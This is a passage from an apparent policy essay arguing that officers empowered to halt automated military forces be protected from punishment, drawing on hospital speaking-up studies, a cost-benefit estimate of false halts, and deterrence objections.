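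A more recent experiment by Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) tested whether training helps people speak up. They put 71 practicing anesthesiologists through a simulated operation in which a surgeon, a nurse and another anesthesiologist each did something questionable. Participants who had first attended a workshop on speaking up challenged these colleagues no more often than those who hadn't. The doctors said they were held back by doubt about whether there was a problem, respect for the other person's experience and the reaction they expected. A law can reduce only the last of these. The participants were fully qualified doctors, so junior officers might find speaking up even harder.

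Surveys show that fear of blame is common even where managers encourage openness. A 2018 federal collection of surveys covered about 383,000 respondents at 630 American hospitals. On average, only 47% answered positively when asked whether their hospital treated mistakes without blame, and about half felt free to question people with more authority.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital that copied Toyota's practice of letting any worker stop the production line. From 2002, its staff had to stop and report anything likely to harm a patient, and senior managers responded at once. Cathie Furman and Robert Caplan (2007) reported that alerts rose from about three a month in 2002 to 17 a month in 2005. This suggests that people use the power to stop work more once they see managers respond. There was no comparison hospital, though, and the count includes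 reports that didn't interrupt treatment.

These studies are a reason to test halt-holders with realistic drills. A military that only asked its officers whether they would halt a faulty force would probably get the same confident answers as Hofling did. In a drill, an officer could see a wrong target list on the screen without knowing it was an exercise, and the command post could block the order before it reached any machine. Commanders could then thank everyone who halted on reasonable grounds, including those who misread the situation. If they praised only those who were right, officers would learn to wait until they were certain.

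### The worry about careless halts

Protecting people who can order a halt should make them more willing to do so when something really is wrong. The main objection is that people who cannot be punished for mistakes will make more of them. This is plausible, and the carrier study has no figures that could rule it out. Whether protection helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

If a promise of protection raises each witness's chance of acting from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance that at least one of the five stops the force rises from 83% to 92%. With the figures used to weigh penalties, this avoids an average loss of 90 a year, while each needless five-hour halt causes a loss of 50. The promise is therefore worthwhile unless it adds more than 1.8 needless halts a year to the 2.4 already expected, an increase of 75%.

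In combat, a needless five-hour halt causes a loss of 500, so one extra false halt every five or six years would offset the benefit of promising protection. Cancelling false halts faster would be a better answer than weakening protection in combat. If a superior on watch ends each one within 15 minutes, the loss falls to 25, and the promise could add more than three false halts a year and still be worthwhile.

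A military that protected officers with the power to order halts might see more halts because those officers had stopped hiding their doubts, so a rise would not prove carelessness. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that those with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded rates of medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. Only a review of each halt could show whether openness or carelessness explained the rise.

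The promise need not cover careless halts, and the military can retrain or replace someone who keeps making the same mistake. But a hostile commander could use replacement to remove a halt-holder who is often right, so the reviewers should make that decision rather than the commander whose machines stopped.

Another objection is that this protection might weaken deterrence. Sonya McMullen, a former Air Force missile officer, told Radiolab that nuclear deterrence fails if the other side doubts that a country will respond to an attack. An enemy who knows that any of 200 people can stop an automated force without fear of punishment might doubt that it will fight. This is a strong reason to exclude nuclear weapons and air defenses under attack from the rule. It is a weaker reason to exclude other drones, because an enemy would also know that a superior can cancel the halt and that the machines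 will resume within hours.
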